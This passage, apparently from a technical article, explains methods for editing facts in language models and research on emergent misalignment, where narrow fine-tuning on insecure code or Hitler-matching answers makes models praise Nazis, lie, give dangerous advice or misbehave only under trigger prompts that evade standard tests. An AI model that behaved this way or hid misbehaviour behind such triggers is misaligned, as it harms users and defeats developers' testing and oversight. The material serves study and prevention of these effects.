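To get the key for the Space Needle, the researchers put 50 short random texts in front of the name, one at a time, and average the activations at its last token. They find the new value, v, by gradient descent. With all the weights fixed, they adjust the block's output until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". A second term in this search keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. The new matrix is then:

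W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the old matrix and W′ the new one.
- v − Wk is the intended change, the difference between the new value and the present one.
- C is a matrix that records how strongly the keys in ordinary text point in each direction. The researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. Multiplying k by its inverse, C⁻¹, shrinks the part of k that lies in common directions.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number. Dividing by it makes W′k exactly equal to v.

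The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. It also changes the output for any other key b that overlaps with k. The change at b is the intended change multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀb / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Suppose each key has only two numbers. The Space Needle's key is k = (1, 0) and the Statue of Liberty's is b = (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity matrix, all directions count as equally common. The share is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris also shifts the Statue of Liberty's output by 60% of the intended change.

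Now suppose that b is common in ordinary text, represented by C = I + 9bbᵀ. Then C⁻¹k is (0.676, −0.432), and the share becomes 0.06 / 0.676, or about 9%. The edit still gives the Space Needle exactly the value v.

This protection can disturb the outputs for rare subjects. A rare subject with the key (0, 1) has no overlap with k, so the first version of the edit left it unchanged. The second version moves its output by 64% of the intended change, in the opposite direction. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to avoid such collisions, but a regression test made up of well-known subjects could still miss damage to obscure ones.

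This formula lets a developer calculate, before making an edit, how far the layer's output will move for any known key. That makes the edit more predictable than most changes to a neural network. However, the calculation covers only that layer, and later layers transform its output before the model answers.

### What a single edit changes

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into models. They made 7,500 of these edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. They also tested similar subjects that share the original answer, such as other Seattle landmarks when an edit changes the location of one. The true answer remained more probable than the new one for 75.4% of these neighbours, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning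 of one layer scored 87.9% on rephrased prompts but only 40.4% on neighbours.

One ROME edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then described him as a physician in several contexts, and the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than those from a restricted form of fine-tuning.

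Editing a fact does not reliably change the facts that follow from it. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is probably because ROME takes its key from the subject's name. A prompt that begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" does not contain "Space Needle", so it produces a different key.

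Edits can also make a model produce new claims that nobody intended. After the edit to Curie's field, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine and naming the surgeon Joseph Lister as his collaborator. Both claims are plausible for someone who worked in medicine, but the edit did not imply them. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new facts with no basis in evidence. A programmer who corrects one field in a database does not expect the software to invent other entries to match.

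### Tracing is a poor guide to where to edit

Causal tracing seemed to explain why ROME worked, since tracing effects and editing success were both highest in the middle layers. But Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared the two for each of 652 facts that the open model GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and then tried to overwrite it at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect.

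Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

That comparison is a slightly unfair test of tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among the others to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

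An edit can succeed in a layer that tracing did not pick out, because every layer adds to the same running total. Suppose three layers contribute 1, 4 and 1 points in favour of "Seattle" over "Paris". Tracing would pick out the middle one. If a developer changes the third layer's contribution from 1 to −6, the total falls to −1 and the model answers "Paris", although that layer had supplied only a sixth of the original total. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from several others.

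Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But a developer who wants to correct a particular fact gains almost nothing by tracing that fact first.

### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time, and applying it again and again damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts many facts together. It calculates one update for the whole batch:

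Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys of all the facts, R contains their intended changes, and Δ is what the developer adds to W. C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects existing knowledge more but makes the new facts fit less exactly.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Layer 3 gets a sixth of the change, layer 4 gets a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. Each change affects the layers above it, so MEMIT measures the activations again after every step.

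After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of rephrased ones. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%. Accuracy on unrelated questions from the zsRE benchmark fell from 27.0% to 26.6% with MEMIT and to 0.9% with ROME. These questions are a weak test of locality. The ROME paper had already noted that they cover a huge range of subjects, while damage is most likely among an edited subject's neighbours.

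Developers rarely know all their corrections in advance, so they would also need to edit the same model repeatedly. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested this in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* with 2,000 CounterFact edits, applying MEMIT to one fact at a time. As the edits accumulated, GPT-J did steadily worse on neighbouring facts. MEMIT withstood individual destabilising edits better than ROME but did not prevent the gradual decline.

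*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts each change to directions that existing knowledge does not use. In the example with two numbers, only one direction is at right angles to the Statue of Liberty's key, (0.8, −0.6). An update that responds only to that direction leaves the Statue of Liberty's output unchanged. If the developer also wanted to protect a second key that pointed in a different direction, no free direction would remain and the edit would be impossible.

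In a real model, Fang and colleagues estimate which directions are in use from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats directions whose use falls below a small threshold as free. A further term protects earlier edits. They prove that projecting an edit onto unused directions leaves the outputs for preserved knowledge unchanged, but in practice this guarantee is approximate and covers only what their sample represents.

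Their results after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B reflect this limit. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its score for neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which is substantial damage, although MEMIT did worse at 51.6%. AlphaEdit's advantage on edited prompts also depends on the model, since MEMIT reached 98.6% in the same team's tests on GPT-J.

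### What happens when the model has to write the answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that standard tests greatly overstate how well editing works. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. The methods succeeded about 96% of the time on standard tests, but averaged 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer the questions as it would for a user.

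Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while the model predicts the next one. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert". The test replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the second word. If the model then gets "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right, it scores two out of three, although it might never have mentioned Röntgen without the supplied words.

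Standard tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. When an edited model was left to stop on its own, it often repeated the answer over and over or added something false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". With ROME on Llama 3 8B, this difference alone lowered the success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%. Some of these failures contain the edited fact, so the lower score may understate how often the model learned it, though a user would still see a bad answer.

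The differences grew when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE keep the edits in added modules.

| Method | Standard test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits | Score on unrelated questions, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
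| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

GRACE left unrelated answers intact but hardly changed the ones it was meant to correct. FT-M kept more of its edits than any other method but preserved almost none of the unrelated answers. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 9.3% after 1,000 edits for all methods except FT-M, but their figures show that this average includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 3%.

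Making the edits in larger batches helped MEMIT, but no method the study tested this way reached 30% after 1,000 edits. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits and rechecked the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch dropped sharply as later batches were added, so the edits did not last even through more edits of the same kind. The study did not test whether they would last through ordinary fine-tuning, which changes far more weights.

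Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, and its high scores come from its own developers. The later paper *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents RoSE, a method for editing several facts about the same subject, and compares it with AlphaEdit and other methods on whether edited models can use the new facts while following instructions. RoSE scored 64.9% overall on Qwen2.5-7B after 40 successive edits, ahead of AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE. On Llama-3.1-8B it led up to 20 edits, with 67.3%, but fell to 59.2% at 40. The results are encouraging for small numbers of edits, but the paper concludes that longer sequences need further work.

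*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes LightEdit, a method that relies less on rewriting what the model has stored. LightEdit selects the corrections relevant to a question and makes the model's old answer less probable. The paper reports that it handles continual updates with fewer resources than earlier methods.

### Repairing image classifiers

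Software engineering researchers have also worked on repairing neural networks that classify pictures, where the fault is a wrong label instead of a wrong fact. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five classifiers, ranging from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer one for a thousand kinds of object. The study used separate pictures for repair and testing, which some earlier studies had not done.

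Six of the methods retrain or adjust the whole model, often with extra examples similar to its mistakes. Two change particular layers. The other eight, like ROME, first try to locate the part responsible for the mistake and then change only that part, which in these methods is a set of individual neurons or weights.

| What the method changes | Mistakes fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Pictures newly mislabelled |
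|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.8% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers | 6.0% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Particular neurons | 7.3% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

The last column gives regressions as a share of all test pictures. The averages leave out five runs in which accuracy fell by more than 10%. All five used whole-model methods, so the averages make those methods look better than they are.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same even when an edit causes many regressions. The Editable Training method fixed 36.5% of a model's mistakes but caused regressions on 12.4% of all test pictures. For a classifier that starts with 65.5% accuracy, as one of the five did, fixing 36.5% of mistakes corrects about 12.6% of all pictures. Its accuracy would barely change, even though about a quarter of its labels would. Another method, GenMuNN, caused no regressions on four of the five classifiers, but it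 also fixed none of their mistakes.

Only 11 of the 63 usable runs fixed more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods. Results were also worse on larger networks. Apricot, which trains 20 extra models to guide its changes to the weights, fixed over 70% of the mistakes in the digit classifier, but it fixed only 2.6% in a 69-layer network and ruined the 249-layer one.

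You et al. reduced the side effects by combining the predictions of the original and repaired models, though they note that this does not address the cause. The study includes no language models, so its results do not apply directly to ROME. However, the neuron-level methods lowered accuracy most on average, which weakens the assumption that the most narrowly targeted repair is the safest.

### Does the network contain separate facts?

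Correcting "one fact" assumes that the network stores that fact separately. ROME's results give this some support. A single change to one matrix altered the answers to most rephrased questions but didn't change the answers about most neighbouring subjects. That would be surprising if the model had memorised each sentence independently.

A ROME edit, though, does not match a fact as a person would count it. The key comes from the subject's name alone, so the Space Needle's city, height and architect all share one key, and the edit replaces the layer's whole output for that name. The height survives only if the new value happens to preserve it, or if the extra term in the search for v protects it. A person would regard the reverse statement about Seattle's landmark as the same fact, but it has a different key, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

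The researchers construct the new value by gradient descent to produce the answer they want, rather than finding it in the network. Hase and colleagues found that researchers can then insert it at many layers, including ones where tracing finds little sign of the original fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the layer had stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues propose that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and leave the idea for others to test.

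The evidence fits a network that stores reusable information about subjects, which researchers divide into facts through the prompts they choose. That division may be good enough for correcting a wrong capital city. It helps less with the faults in OpenAI's models, because a tendency to flatter users or mention goblins has no single subject from which to derive a key.

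## Side effects of narrow training: emergent misalignment

Developers usually change a general tendency, such as flattery, by fine-tuning the model on examples of the behaviour they want. This can also change its answers on subjects the examples don't cover. In an extreme case reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained chat models only to write insecure code, and the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by being hostile or deceptive.

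### The insecure-code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, that the users had not asked for flawed code and the assistant gave no warning. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

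The researchers also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the standard test, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's behaviour implies bad intentions.

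About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report these figures in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, citing the version of the study published in 2026. They also give a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. However, the rate depends heavily on which questions are used. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate in the original study was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

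Other teams have reproduced the effect. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the recipe for the Qwen model and found 6.6% of coherent answers misaligned; the original 4.7% is within their margin of error. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Even harmless examples can cause some misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and some of its answers to unrelated questions became misaligned.

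### Hitler's favourite composer and poisoned fish

Betley and colleagues later studied what they call weird generalization, in which a narrow behaviour in the training data leads to a broader one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. The trained model behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned, according to Dubiński and colleagues. A reviewer who read the 90 answers one at a time might have found nothing objectionable.

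In a later experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning that the model passes general tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data.

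### The "toxic persona" feature

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They reproduced the insecure-code result and found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers.

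To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a form of model diffing:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of the model.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had increased.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
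4. They looked at the texts in which each of the ten was most active.

The strongest feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", was active in quotations from morally questionable characters and in jailbreaks with instructions for the model to play a character. Several of the other features represented sarcasm.

Adding the toxic persona feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. The second result is more informative because it indicates that the fine-tuned models relied on this direction. But this feature was not the whole cause. Models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehaviour.

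Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns many characters during pretraining. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code than a helpful assistant is, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the training examples. The same character also recommends crimes. The character's role is similar to that of the shared weight in the toy customer-service model.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Other researchers emphasise the damage that fine-tuning does. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that it erodes the model's earlier safety training, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it also damages the model's ability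 to keep different characters apart. Erosion of safety training can't be the only cause, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

### How completely retraining reverses it

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four make 140.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

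The standard questions can also make a repair look more complete than it is. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good chat answers, and its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell almost to zero. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was low, at 0.41%, but still above the original model's rate of zero.

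When the training data mixed 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat from the start, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the Python format. Developers who ran only the standard test would have missed the higher rate.

### Preventative steering

Developers can instead try to stop a model from learning the broad behaviour, such as by choosing what it learns from each example or by confining the learning to certain weights. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025. This method changes the model's activations during training using persona vectors, which are directions in its activation space that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy.

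To find one, researchers put the same questions to a model under two system prompts, one calling for an evil assistant and the other for a helpful one. They keep the answers that fit the prompts and average the activations, h, over each set. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the calculation as:

persona vector e = average h for evil answers − average h for helpful answers

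During fine-tuning, the developers replace h with h + αe, where α sets the strength. They stop adding the vector when training ends.

Adding an evil direction to a model's activations during training can leave the model less evil. In an example with invented numbers, the model's own activation along that direction, a, starts at 0, and the model predicts the insecure code best when the total activation along the direction is 3. If the developers add s, the loss is (a + s − 3)², and training moves a to 3 − s.

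| Amount the developers add during training (s) | Model's own activation after training (a) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

With s = 3, the loss is zero from the start, so the gradient is zero too and a does not change. The developers have supplied the trait from outside, so training does not push the model to learn it.

Real models can fit the data in other ways, and the protection is often only partial. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the models' scores for the trait rose to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores with the strongest steering the team tried.

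| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed. But steering also changed how often the models carried out harmful requests, which is unrelated to either trait. In the smaller Qwen model, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of such requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of this improvement may have come from reversing the effect of the hallucination data, which had made the models far more compliant. In Llama, steering against sycophancy raised the rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

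Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering worked very well against emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning. But it also made the models worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the data, and in reinforcement learning it could stop them from learning the task at all.

Steering in the opposite direction can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt steered a Qwen2.5 model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, and its misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. One possible reason is that the model learns to add back what the developers subtract during training, as in the first row of the table with invented numbers, where they subtract 2. Drake and Eberstadt instead think that when the training data is openly harmful, the persona is only one part of what the model learns, so removing it doesn't remove the rest.

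### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes chosen directions during training. The researchers look for directions with a sparse autoencoder or principal components, and pick those that seem to represent the unwanted concept. If u is such a direction, with length 1, they replace each activation h with:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

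For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The later layers receive a zero along u however strongly the model uses that direction, so training cannot lower the loss by strengthening it. After training, the researchers stop modifying the activations.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. In a related experiment, Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice. This cut the model's misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and made its answers more coherent, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the training would have been useless to a developer who wanted that behaviour.

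Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, but none removed the misalignment. In the most revealing case, the misalignment came back through the directions that the edit had cleared.

### Inoculation prompting

Two teams published a simpler method, inoculation prompting, in October 2025. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples and leave it out when people use the model.

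Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English by default. The instruction makes Spanish words more likely before any training. If it raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.11, so training does little to make Spanish the default.

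The same team added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training models on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks and the unusual tastes. The prompt almost eliminated the broad misalignment in GPT-4.1. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, and they followed general instructions about as well as models trained without the prompt. A similar-looking prompt that mentioned writing code but not flaws did not work. When Drake and Eberstadt tried inoculation on a Qwen2.5 model trained on insecure code, its misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to zero.

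Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on milder faults in small open models. In one test, they trained Gemma 2B on mathematics problems in which the user's answer was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Most prompts that told the model the user was right reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. But changing one word in one of these prompts, from "Behave" to "Respond", made it much less effective.

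Developers can partly predict which prompts will work. In four of five cases, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts drew out the behaviour, so this check did not help. The method can also make a model worse at following instructions when the training data contains no fault, as it did with clean examples from Reddit.

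### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation can teach a model to misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with the one used in training. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led models to call themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers, although the rates varied widely between training runs.

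One of the original controls had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a way to look for such triggers. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were similar to those from the inoculation prompt, and similarity in activations predicted this effect better than similarity in wording. Training on the model's own answers also helped, lowering GPT-4.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6% with a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers.

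Results conflict on how well inoculation works in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues report that requesting an evil trait can stop a model from learning the task. Dubiński and colleagues, however, cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation substantially reduced misalignment in the company's own reinforcement learning. The tasks and models differed, so neither result shows how well the method works in general.

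Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways to prevent emergent misalignment and got the best overall results by mixing in safe examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. They left out refusals, which had made the models less coherent. The added examples protected the models from emergent misalignment while still letting them learn the narrow task, but this method requires more training.

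### Can developers predict it from the data?

Developers can check data before training by running the examples through the model and measuring how far the activations point along a persona vector, such as one for "evil". *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed this to flag suspicious datasets. They also found that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more evil, which few reviewers would have expected. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that combining persona vectors with estimates of each example's effect on the weights improves accuracy. Both methods require someone to choose the trait to look for.

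The toxic persona feature can also act as an early warning. Wang and colleagues found that its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misalignment. They had to fine-tune the model first, so the method can catch a problem before release but not before training.

A single training step is a less reliable guide. Nadaf measured how far the first step on a dataset shifted the model towards misaligned answers, and this shift correlated well with later changes, at 0.77 to 0.80. But most of that correlation reflected how easily training changed the answers to particular questions. Ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did, so a developer could not have used the measure to identify the dangerous dataset.

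The result also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Low-rank updates made 3.4% of its answers misaligned, while updating all the weights made 0.3% misaligned. Their predictor, which measures how much the persona helps to lower the loss, ranked four datasets in the right order, which a random ranking would do one time in 24.

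Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such predictions in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and asked forecasters which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour would increase. On a set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted correctly 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance.

The team did better by dividing the problem into parts. An AI agent read the data and rated how consistently the data encouraged each kind of misbehaviour and how broad the effect might be. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with the existing behaviour of the model being trained and the frequency of each problem in earlier training runs. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on stronger models and new datasets.

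That accuracy would still produce many false alarms, because only about 22% of the cases in the full test involved a real increase. If the forecaster is equally accurate on cases with and without an increase, 1,000 forecasts would give about 153 correct warnings and 236 false ones. The researchers also used the forecaster's ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real set of training conversations. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on multiple-choice tests of alignment, but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

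## Using interpretability during training: Goodfire's intentional design

Preventative steering, concept ablation and inoculation prompting all limit what a model learns from its data, but developers first have to know which trait to guard against. Goodfire wants them to identify it by examining the model's internals during training. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out this plan in February 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

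McGrath calls current practice "guess-and-check". Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the settings in a way they hope will help, and train again. He wants them to be able to see during training what each example is teaching the model, and keep only the lessons they want. Gradient descent would still set the weights.

### Splitting a gradient into features

In McGrath's example, a model trains on simple arithmetic problems solved in pirate-speak. It gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

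To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculates how the loss on a text depends on each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. This requires a different gradient from the one that updates the weights. It measures how steeply the loss would rise as each activation increased. The score for a feature is:

score = average over all tokens of a × (d · g)

- a is the strength of the feature at a token.
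- d is the feature's direction.
- g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token.
- d · g is the inner product of the two. It gives the slope of the loss along the feature's direction.

If the score is negative, strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it. The table shows an example for a two-token text, with invented numbers for a and d · g.

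| Token | Arithmetic feature | Pirate feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Arrr" | 0 × −0.1 = 0 | 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 |
| "7" | 2 × −0.5 = −1.0 | 1 × −0.2 = −0.2 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Both averages are negative, so training on this text would teach the model arithmetic and pirate-speak, and pirate-speak slightly more. In McGrath's real example, training would also have strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic or pirate-speak.

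The score is only an estimate, because it describes a small change in activations, whereas training changes weights. A feature that is inactive throughout the text always scores zero, even if training would activate it. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and thinks researchers need much better ways to interpret gradients.

### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

A developer who wants a model to learn only the arithmetic might remove the pirate direction from the gradient at every step. McGrath reports that this eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the same thing. The training texts are still full of pirate-speak, so any change that makes pirate words more likely lowers the loss.

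Suppose two weights, p and q, both make the model talk like a pirate, and the loss is (p + q − 3)². Both start at zero. If the developer knows only about p and blocks its gradient, q rises to 3 and the model talks like a pirate anyway. Preventative steering avoids this by supplying the trait from outside instead of blocking it. Goodfire calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients.

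*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues that blocking a direction can still work when the model has another good way to fit the data. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so getting around the block only has to be harder than learning the alternative. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, which may be why concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment. A model trained on pirate texts has no such alternative, because it cannot fit them without predicting pirate words.

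McGrath writes that some algorithms can select the arithmetic and leave out the pirate-speak, but he gives no measurements for this example. He concedes that there are easier solutions, such as generating the same arithmetic in plain English. His approach, by contrast, would work on each example during training, without new data. A user could complain about the pirate-speak in ordinary words, and the software would match the complaint to the labelled features. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might make such choices for every training example.

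The labels would have to stay accurate while the weights change, and McGrath considers this perhaps the hardest problem. Du and Tang (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, also warn that researchers can't directly apply sparse autoencoders to track changes across training. They developed a method that can track these changes and used it to identify features that reinforcement learning had affected. Steering the original model with these features recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Like Shone and Dunlap's finding about fine-tuning, this suggests that many labels could stay accurate through further training.

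### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

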